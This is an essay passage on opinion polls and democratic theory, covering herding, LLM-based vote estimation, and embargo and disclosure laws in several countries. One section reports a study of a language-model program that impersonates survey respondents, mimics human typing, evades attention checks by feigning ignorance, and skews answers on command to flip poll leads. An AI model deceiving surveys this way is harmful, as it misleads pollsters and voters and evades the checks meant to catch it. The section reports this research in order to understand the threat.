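Pollsters can also make their errors more alike by herding, which means adjusting results towards those of other firms. A firm whose figures differ from the others' will be embarrassed if they turn out to be wrong, so it may revise its assumptions about who will vote, or decide not to publish the poll. Suppose five firms each interview 1,000 people, and the last four publish the midpoint between their own result and the first firm's. The margin of error for each of those four polls falls from 3.1 points to 2.2, but the margin for the average of all five rises from 1.4 points to 2.0, because the first firm's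 sample now makes up 60% of the average rather than 20%.

Polls that agree too closely are one sign of herding. If 20 firms each polled 1,000 people in an even race, all 20 would land within a point of the true figure only about once in three million times. Weighting by how people voted last time can legitimately reduce the scatter between polls, so close agreement isn't proof of herding.

### Why shared errors are worse for the epistemic theory

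An epistemic democrat can tolerate a lot of random error, because if residents are each right 55% of the time, the majority in a random poll of 1,001 of them is almost always right. But suppose people who favour the better scheme are harder to reach, so that every poll understates its support by 6 points and records 49% on average. Interviewing more people then makes the wrong result more likely. The better scheme leads in about 26% of polls of 1,001 people, but in only 2.3% of polls of 10,001.

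More polls don't help either if they all have the same fault, though a reader who sees ten firms agree will naturally treat them as ten independent sources. A shared error creates a real danger that a small share of voters could swing the result by copying a wrong poll. That danger seemed remote as long as polls of fairly competent voters were almost never wrong.

Readers could subtract a shared error if they knew its size, but the error in one election is a poor guide to the error in the next. The 2020 forecasts overstated support for Democrats, while the New Jersey polls understated it. The epistemic democrat should therefore care less about each poll's margin of error than about whether pollsters use different methods and publish what they find. A few imprecise polls with different faults may be more useful to her than a dozen precise ones with the same fault.

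### What a perfect poll would leave unanswered

Suppose the newspaper could learn every resident's voting intention each morning without error. The aggregative theorist would have little to object to except the polls' effects on turnout. Orr and Levy's objection would be just as strong, because the paper would still print percentages without reasons. The illusion Herbst describes, that the public has already spoken, might even become more convincing, since nobody could dismiss the figures as unreliable, and some residents would presumably question the need to vote.

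A deliberative theorist can answer that even a perfect record of what people say before a discussion doesn't show what they would decide after one. Revel and Pénigaud argue that preferences depend on the context in which people make a decision, and warn against using AI summaries of collective opinion to make binding decisions.

False figures can still harm discussion if they make a large group look too small to need an answer. An error of 2 or 3 points hardly matters, because 25% of the town deserves an answer as much as 28% does. So the deliberative theorist needs polls to be only roughly right about which views people hold.

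### Estimating votes from social media

Since so few people answer pollsters, some researchers estimate opinion from what people have already written. Cerina and Duch did this for the 2020 presidential election. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected posts mentioning Trump or Biden on Twitter, now X, and selected 4,459 users who had posted at least ten times.
2. A language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, read ten posts by each user along with the user's profile. It then guessed the user's state, age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, vote in 2016 and intended vote.
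3. A statistical model used these guesses to estimate how each of 117,844 types of American would vote. Population figures gave the number of people of each type.
4. A correction allowed for the over-representation of some parties' supporters among the users. To make it, the researchers had to know each party's national support, which they took from FiveThirtyEight's averages.

The estimates were nearly as accurate as ordinary polling. The typical error on the gap between the parties was 6 points, against 5 for FiveThirtyEight. Labelling with the model cost about one cent per user. However, the ranges that should have contained the result in 90% of states did so in only 65%. When Cerina and Duch used 30,154 users but required only five posts from each, the typical error rose to 10 points and the ranges contained the result in just 14% of states. They found that larger samples produced narrower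 ranges, which are more likely to miss the result when the central estimate is wrong. They also blame poor labels, because the model had less text from each user.

Even with ten posts, the quality of the labels varied. In a sample of 1,000, the model would have put about 590 more people into the top income bracket than a human rater would. A newer model would probably label people better. The researchers also ran the test after the election, with a model whose training data extended to September 2021 and so could have included the result. They think it unlikely that this led the model to produce thousands of separate labels that added up to the right totals. A test run before the result is known is better evidence. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) found its first estimates for that year's race "broadly exchangeable" with those of other pollsters.

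The fourth step matters most to an epistemic democrat because the correction uses an average of ordinary polls, so any error in that average carries over into the new estimate. In 2020 the social media estimates and FiveThirtyEight's forecasts leaned towards the Democrats by 5 and 4 points respectively. Agreement between the two would therefore be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### Four objections to very detailed polls

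Machine learning can produce estimates for much smaller groups than an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. Cerina and Rouméas argue in *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* that this predictive power is potentially desirable for electoral democracy, and they defend it against four objections. Each objection is more serious under some theories of democracy than others.

The privacy objection is that collecting, storing and publishing detailed data about voting preferences could harm people. The data can describe very small groups. In Cerina and Duch's population figures, one group is Asian women over 65 in Wyoming who have a degree and a household income between $50,000 and $75,000, and who didn't vote in 2016. The estimated number of such women is 0.06. Anyone who knew a woman like this could look up a guess at her vote.

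If the newspaper in the flood town published estimates for each street, a landlord who wanted the channel might pressure tenants in a street that favoured the wall. All three theories count this as a harm, because the tenants' ballots might no longer record what they wanted or believed, and a threat rather than an argument would have moved them. The landlord could also punish people because of a wrong estimate. These risks are a reason to publish figures only for larger areas, and a voter deciding how to vote in her constituency doesn't need figures for her street.

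The autonomy objection is that polls interfere with independent judgement. An aggregative theorist like Horn, who counts whatever people want on polling day, gives it little weight. It is most serious for the epistemic theory, because the jury theorem requires independence, and a voter who sees a detailed poll may be more tempted to copy people like herself than to copy the whole town. But detail also makes a poll better evidence. If the best scheme differs from street to street, a resident learns little from the town's overall figure and more from the views of people whose houses flood as often as hers. The deliberative theory is concerned with whether she has considered the reasons, and a detailed poll can at least show her whose reasons to ask for.

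The tactical voting objection is that it is troubling if people use polls to vote strategically. More detailed polls mostly weaken this objection for an aggregative theorist. In a country with many constituencies, a national poll can mislead a voter about which candidate is second in her own constituency, and she may desert the one who could have won, as B's supporters did after the false poll. An accurate local estimate would prevent that. Local estimates do less to answer the objection for an epistemic theorist who wants voters to express sincere judgements, or for a deliberative theorist who thinks campaigns already contain too much calculation about who can win.

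The manipulation objection is that malicious actors could systematically bias predictions to change how people vote. The example of the false poll among the 100 voters shows why an aggregative theorist should take this seriously even if nobody's preferences change. An epistemic democrat can object that the forger leads voters to err together in a direction the forger chooses. A deliberative theorist objects to the deception itself, whether or not it changes the result.

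Manipulation may be harder to catch in more detailed polls. Dozens of firms poll a national race, so a forged poll may stand out, but perhaps only one firm will publish an estimate for a particular constituency. If voters act on a false estimate, the election result may then appear to confirm it.

### Machine-written answers

Someone can falsify a poll without owning a polling firm. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers online surveys by itself. The program gives a language model an invented person's age, income, education and other details, keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent, and imitates human typing and mouse movements.

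Survey firms use attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, to catch careless people and simple bots. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Some researchers also set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of these, often saying it didn't know the answer in words that suited the invented person's education.

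Westwood then told the program to favour one American party while still reporting the invented person's own party truthfully. On a question about the 2028 presidential election, the Republican share was 38% without this instruction, 97% when the program was told to favour Republicans, and 1% when it was told to favour Democrats. He calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents.

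The same arithmetic applies to the 100-voter example. If the newspaper's poll has 1,000 genuine respondents, of whom 350 name B and 250 name C, a forger must add 101 false supporters of C to put C ahead. If the genuine figures are 310 and 290, the forger needs only 21.

Westwood thinks that polls drawing random telephone numbers or addresses are probably immune to this kind of forgery, and that polls that recruit anyone who clicks on a link are most at risk. A forger would also have to get invented people onto a survey firm's panel, and the firm would then have to select them.

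The attack is possible, but machine-written answers seem to be rare so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found text probably not written by a human in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses collected by 12 companies. At a 13th company, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, funded the study and created the detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate the danger from AI by treating distinct risks as one, but one of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

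People also fake answers for money. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that an apparent bot is often a person in another country who speaks little English and wants the payment.

Whether false answers favour the same option matters more to a poll's reader than whether a machine wrote them. Suppose 55% of genuine respondents favour the wall over the channel, and 16% of all answers are false. If the false answers are random, the poll still puts the wall ahead with 54.2%, but if they all favour the channel, the wall's share falls to 46.2%. An epistemic democrat can tolerate the mostly random errors of people who click through surveys for money, but not the shared error introduced by a campaign to sway the result.

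### Polls without respondents

Some companies go further and ask a language model how people would answer, without consulting anyone in particular, whereas in Cerina and Duch's method the model labels real users' posts. IPS Commons mentions one success, in which Stanford researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people in depth and built AI profiles that reproduced their survey answers with 85% accuracy. It also describes a case that drew bad publicity, in which the news company Axios reported "findings" about public trust in doctors and nurses from Aaru, an AI firm, in March 2026.

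Simulations without such interviews have done worse. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) found an error of 6.6 points for the whole sample, but 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the model pulled every group towards an even split. Verasight, which published the paper, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge a simulation by its overall figure, since errors within groups can partly cancel out in the total.

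Simulations can also miss changes of opinion. Harvard's Ash Center described an experiment in which a model with training data ending in September 2021 simulated liberals who mostly opposed American intervention in Ukraine and conservatives who supported it. Real people surveyed after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 divided the other way. In *AI is coming for polling, too*, the pollster Jackson (2025) also points to Arizonans who voted in 2024 for both Donald Trump and Ruben Gallego, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. When she asked a developer of AI polls how his algorithm would predict such voters, he had no real answer.

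A newer model's training data would cover the invasion, but its answers about later events would still be guesses. Even an accurate simulation would give an aggregative theorist a prediction of people's preferences rather than a count of them. An epistemic democrat would get a summary of what the model had already learned but no new evidence from the riverbank, and ten simulations from the same model would share its mistakes.

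Saura García (2025), in *Synthetification of public opinion*, argues more broadly that generative AI has fostered a synthetic public opinion, in which artificial content predominates over real content and people struggle to tell them apart. He lists the breakdown of communicative action, Habermas's term for talk that aims at mutual understanding, among the consequences. In the flood town, a simulation could give the newspaper plausible reasons for wanting the channel as well as a percentage. Residents might find those reasons worth thinking about, but there would be no person behind them whom residents could question or owe an answer.

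## Laws that restrict or regulate published polls

A reader can't tell from a percentage alone whether pollsters interviewed 1,000 residents, paid people to click through a form or asked a language model. A disclosure rule therefore requires publishers to report a poll's sponsor, questions, sample, dates and margin of error along with the result. An embargo prohibits publishing the poll until after the vote. Orr and Levy recommend disclosure at all times and an embargo on voting-intention polls throughout the campaign.

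### How common the rules are

The survey research associations WAPOR and ESOMAR (2023) asked 200 experts about the rules in 157 countries. They found that 46% of the countries limit the publication of polls before elections, 15% allow no election polling, and 34% have election polls and no embargo. They had no answer for the remaining countries. Nearly three in five countries with election polls and a known rule therefore have an embargo.

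*Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (Frankovic and Jodice, 2024) reports that 20% of countries had embargoes in 1984, 45% in 2002 and 55% in 2017. Some of that rise may come from which countries were surveyed, since the 1984 survey covered only 45 countries. The associations planned to repeat the survey in 2026.

Embargoes are most common in Latin America, where 79% of countries have one, and in Europe, where 65% do. According to ESOMAR's *The Freedom to Conduct and Publish Opinion Polls* (2022), the median length in Latin America is seven days, while half of the European embargoes last only two or three. Six countries have embargoes of 30 days or more. Governments have shortened some embargoes, occasionally because a court required it. Orr and Levy report that by 2016 Italy had cut its embargo from 28 days to 15 and France from seven to two.

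Disclosure is often voluntary. In a 2012 industry survey that Orr and Levy cite, most countries required pollsters to publish basic facts such as the sample and the type of interview, but in four-fifths of those countries the rule came from self-regulation rather than the state.

### Canada's three-day embargo

Until 1998, Canadian law banned the publication of poll results in the last three days of a federal election. The government defended the ban on the narrow ground that a misleading poll might appear too late for anyone to answer it. This concern can fit all three theories, because each provides its own reason to object to misleading polls.

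In *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban by five votes to three. The majority agreed that the ban served an important government aim. But they thought that few voters were at risk, that Canadian voters were not a vulnerable group in danger of manipulation, and that the government had not explained why it hadn't tried a less intrusive measure. According to Canada Watch's *Horse race of another kind* (1999), Justice Bastarache, who wrote for the majority, found it "gravely insulting" to suggest that voters needed shielding from information that might influence them.

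The majority argues that voters can cope with a doubtful poll and that officials shouldn't decide what may influence a vote. The first is a factual claim, and an epistemic democrat relies on much the same confidence when she assumes that voters are more often right than wrong. The second is a principle, and it resembles the aggregative theorist's argument that treating preferences as given respects the people who hold them. Someone who accepts the principle will oppose the ban even if some voters turn out to use polls badly.

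The ruling doesn't settle whether deliberative reasons could justify an embargo, because the government never offered any. In Orr and Levy's reading, the dissenting judges were open to such reasons but limited to the defence the government had presented.

The majority endorsed disclosure as a more proportionate rule, and Parliament adopted a disclosure rule in 2000. Whoever first published an election poll had to name its sponsor and the firm that conducted it, and give the wording of the questions, the sample size and the margin of error. Anyone who repeated the results within 24 hours had to do the same. A publisher whose survey had no statistical validity had to say so. Parliament kept an embargo on new polls only for election day.

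### South Korea's campaign-long embargo

On 11 December 1997, a week before South Korea's presidential election, the journalist Kim Jong-Cheol published an article about recent polls in a national weekly. Korean law banned such reports for the whole 23-day campaign, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. A court fined him a million won, about $445.

South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the law, citing a study suggesting that a poll may draw voters towards the stronger candidate or win sympathy for the weaker one, "distorting the will of voters". This aggregative argument depends on fixed preferences. A poll can distort voters' will only if they had one before they read it and that earlier will is the one that should count. The judges didn't explain why the earlier will should take priority.

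Kim took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty that protects freedom of expression. In *Communication No. 968/2001* (2005), the Committee found that punishing him for publishing an article seven days before the vote did not violate the treaty. It called the 23-day ban "unusually long" but declined to rule on that length, because Kim had published so close to the vote. The decision is therefore narrower than Orr and Levy's description of it as upholding the 23-day ban.

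The Committee's main reason was deliberative. It accepted that a state may give voters a limited period of reflection, free from "considerations extraneous to the issues". A strategic voter would disagree that polls are extraneous, since her choice depends on who can win.

Seven of the 17 members who took part dissented. Six of them jointly wrote that the government had not shown that the article posed any real threat. They also asked why voters should lack information that could help them reach an outcome "most consistent with their overall political preferences". This is nearly the same as the aggregative argument that polls help voters coordinate.

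Their complaint that bandwagon and underdog effects are "mutually contradictory" is weaker, since the two can occur in different elections.

Ruth Wedgwood gave a deliberative argument against the ban in a separate dissent. She called polls "part of the conversation between candidates and citizens". She pointed out that under the Korean law no journalist could report that a candidate seemed to be gaining support because of her views on an issue. Such a report would give voters a reason to discuss the issue.

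Wedgwood's example also blurs Orr and Levy's line between issue polls and voting-intention polls, because such a news report would draw on both.

### The Philippines: an embargo and a disclosure rule

In 2001, Philippine law banned the publication of polls on national candidates for 15 days before an election, and on local candidates for seven. The Commission on Elections said it wanted to prevent manipulated surveys, bandwagon effects and claims made too late to answer. Supporters of the ban also worried that parties would "junk" candidates who looked weak, and that polls would help *dagdag-bawas*, the practice of adding votes to one candidate's count and subtracting them from another's, by showing cheats how many votes they needed to steal. But a cheat with money can commission a private poll, and without published polls the public is less likely to notice a suspicious count.

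In *Social Weather Stations, Incorporated and Kamahalan Publishing Corporation vs. Commission on Elections* (2001), the Supreme Court of the Philippines struck down both embargoes by seven votes to five. Justice Mendoza, for the majority, objected that the law barred the publication of statistical results while letting columnists and commentators keep giving their opinions about the same race. Justice Melo added that "any two-bit scribbler masquerading as a legitimate journalist" could still announce that his candidate was doing well. This is a good epistemic objection, because the law suppressed better evidence about the race than it allowed.

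Mendoza also doubted that a government could do anything about bandwagon voting, which he called a "natural-enough tendency" among people who like to be with the winners, and Horn would add that it doesn't need to try. Justice Kapunan, who led the dissent, thought that the need for orderly and credible elections could outweigh freedom of expression for a few days. Mendoza answered that the Commission could achieve its aims by acting against bogus surveys, without suppressing honest ones.

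Fourteen years later, in *Social Weather Stations, Inc. and Pulse Asia, Inc. vs. Commission on Elections* (2015), the same court upheld the Commission's order that polling firms name everyone who commissioned or paid for published election surveys, including subscribers. However, it found that the Commission had enforced the order unfairly by failing to serve the firms with the order and the criminal complaint.

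The court justified the duty on grounds of political equality. It wrote that the constitution was hostile to contests skewed towards people with the resources "to dominate the deliberative space". The argument is partly aggregative, because money shouldn't give anyone extra weight, and partly deliberative, because readers who know that a candidate's backer paid for a poll can take that into account when they discuss it.

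### Spain's embargo of November 2026

Spain held a general election on 29 November 2026. Article 69.7 of its electoral law prohibits publishing, distributing or reproducing polls in the five days before a vote, so 23 November was the last day on which Spanish media could publish a new one. Elia (2026) explains in *Australia publicará las encuestas electorales del 29N* that pollsters may keep interviewing people during the ban, and that Spanish media may not reproduce polls that foreign media publish.

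Spain's ban on publishing polls just before elections grew out of Manuel Fraga's anger about one poll. On 25 February 1979, a few days before a general election, the newspaper *Diario Ya* published a forecast that his conservative coalition would win seven seats. It won ten, down from the 16 that Fraga's party had won in 1977. Fraga blamed the poll for part of the loss and campaigned for months for a ban. Maldita.es' *Sin encuestas los 5 días antes de las elecciones* (2019), a fact-checkers' history of the ban, dates the law to 1980.

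*Diario Ya* said that a French company had conducted the poll, but one of Fraga's fellow candidates replied that no such company existed. José Ramón Caso, a former deputy, told Maldita.es that the poll came from the CIS, the state's polling institute, and that the governing party's campaign team had passed it to a private firm for publication. If he is right, insiders leaked a poll under a false name, which a disclosure rule with penalties would have addressed more directly than an embargo, since the forecast itself was fairly accurate.

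Publishers have long found ways round the ban. From the 2008 election onwards, media in neighbouring Andorra published Spanish polls during the embargo, sometimes representing the parties by the colours of fruits. An Australian site, *The Adelaide Review*, later took over, and for the 2026 election it planned to publish a new poll by the Spanish firm GESOP on each of the embargo's five days. On the eve of the vote, Qué!'s *La encuesta prohibida en las elecciones del 29-N que esquiva la veda* (2026) reported that the forbidden poll was reaching Spain from the Australian site. Ejerique and Díez also expected polls to circulate on social media as fruit and vegetables, in *Encuestas flash, 'trackings', el Ohio español o las apuestas* (2026).

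On the first day of the ban, Ibáñez (2026) reported in *PP y PSOE se aferran a sus propios sondeos* that the two largest parties, the conservative PP and the Socialist PSOE, were using private polls to adjust their campaigns, and that both expected to win. According to Qué!, each accused the other of leaking polls. The PP also complained to the Central Electoral Board about messages from a senior Valencian Socialist, Vicent Mascarell, which it called disguised polls (Libertad Digital, *El PP denuncia al 'número dos' de Diana Morant*, 2026). Accusations between rivals just before a vote are poor evidence of who leaked what, but they suggest that both parties thought a leak could help.

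### Who knows the figures during an embargo

Kim argued that South Korea's embargo discriminated against people without access to private polls. Orr and Levy report that Peru's Constitutional Court developed this argument most fully, and that France's highest ordinary court made a similar argument, noting that foreign media could publish the figures anyway.

The Spanish case supports the objection, with some qualifications. Party strategists had their own figures, voters who followed the right accounts could find those on the Australian site, and everyone else had to rely on polls from 23 November or earlier. But anyone with an internet connection could open that site, so access to the late figures also depended on how curious a voter was. All voters could read polls until six days before the election, so those who missed the leaks lacked only news of late changes. We also don't know how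 many people saw the leaked figures or voted differently because of them.

Late changes can matter, however. In the original 100-voter example, A wins unless at least six of C's 25 supporters learn that C is running third and switch to B. Suppose B overtakes C only after the embargo begins, and four of C's supporters find a new poll on a foreign site and switch. A still wins, by 40 votes to 39. The embargo therefore helps A, whose supporters don't need to coordinate and will vote for A with or without the poll.

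Private polls could increase that advantage. A's campaign would gain by hinting that C was still second, because C's supporters would then stay with C, and no newspaper could print a poll to correct the hint. Both Spanish parties expected to win, so voters who relied on what the parties said would have heard incompatible claims. A poll figure disguised as the price of a strawberry also rarely comes with a sample size or margin of error.

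Equality can also be a reason for a ban. In *R v Bryan* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a prohibition on sending early election results to places where people were still voting. Bastarache, who had written the majority's reasons against the poll embargo, relied on "informational equality", because some voters would otherwise have general access to information that others lacked. His two positions are consistent. Only western voters can use results from the east before they vote, whereas a poll that every newspaper prints on the same morning is available to all voters, and banning it makes them less equal.

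Orr and Levy's proposed ban on printing leaks might not solve the problem. Spain already forbids its media to reproduce foreign polls, but the polls have still reached voters. An embargo doesn't give voters a period of reflection if they can easily evade it, and if they can't, only the parties have recent figures.

### Disclosure in practice

Israel required pollsters and media to disclose polling data during its 2026 election campaign. Ettinger (2026), in *כדי למנוע מניפולציות*, a report for the news site ynet, describes a letter that the Central Elections Committee sent them in July. From 90 days before the election, they had to send the Committee the data for any published poll within 96 hours of publication, or within 24 hours during the last two weeks. The data included the questions, dates, sponsor, method, number of respondents and population sampled. The aim was to let the public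 see the data and to catch misleading polls, including those with misleading questions.

The letter quoted a judge's warning that polls could have "fateful" effects on parties near the electoral threshold, the share of the vote a party needs to enter parliament. Voters may desert a party they expect to fall short, because votes for it would be wasted. If the threshold is 3% and a party's true support is 3.5%, about one in six random polls of 1,000 people would put the party below 3% by chance alone. Knowing the sample size therefore gives readers a reason not to give up on the party, which they would not get from a mere list of parties predicted to win seats.

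The Israeli deadlines are a weakness because a headline can influence readers long before the data are due, even with the 24-hour limit. Kenya's 2012 law serves ordinary readers better, because anyone who reports a poll within a day of its release must also report its source, sample size and margin of error. The Israeli filings may be more useful to experts who want to check for loaded questions.

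Enforcement can also be weak. In October 2026, Spain's electoral board found that the CIS had broken the law by withholding data about how it adjusted a poll that put the Socialists 11.8 points ahead (El Español, *La Junta Electoral resuelve que el CIS de Tezanos "vulnera la ley"*, 2026). The PP had asked for the data, which article 69.8 of the electoral law required the CIS to provide (ESdiario, *Tezanos, como su jefe Sánchez, castigados por la Junta Electoral*, 2026). The board told the institute's head not to repeat the conduct but refused to open proceedings. It considered the breach minor and without consequences (El Plural, *La JEC rechaza la petición del PP de expedientar a Tezanos*, 2026).

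Disclosure rules can't expose problems that the pollster doesn't know about. If someone has filled an online panel with machine-written answers, an honest firm will publish a false result even though it reports its sample size and margin of error correctly.

### The rule each theory supports

An aggregative theorist who takes preferences as fixed should generally oppose embargoes and support disclosure. She has to assume polls help voters coordinate more often than they mislead them. Disclosure matters to her because a voter thinking of deserting the third-placed option needs to know whether its gap from the second exceeds the margin of error. She could accept a ban of two or three days if false polls often appeared in the last days of campaigns and newspapers could not correct them in time, a danger the Canadian majority thought too small.

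Even if polls change what people want, Horn's version of the theory gives no reason for an embargo, because he counts preferences as they stand on polling day. A theorist who gives priority to earlier preferences has a reason for one only if bandwagon effects are often large enough to change the winner and an embargo would keep the figures from voters.

An epistemic democrat should want the most detailed disclosure, because she needs to know whether ten polls share the same fault. A regulator could require firms to deposit their raw data and weighting methods where other researchers can check them. She would support an embargo if voters judging on their own were barely better than chance and many of them copied the polls. She might also support a short embargo if a late poll prompted the trailing side to publish its best facts when the other side had no time to answer.

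Whether a deliberative theorist should support a ban on publishing polls depends on what journalists and voters discuss without them. If they discuss the parties' programmes, there is a good case for Orr and Levy's campaign-long embargo on voting-intention polls, and Spain's five-day ban starts too late to do much. If they discuss rumours, leaks and poll results disguised as fruit prices, she should prefer to let newspapers publish the polls and require them to explain how pollsters got the figures.
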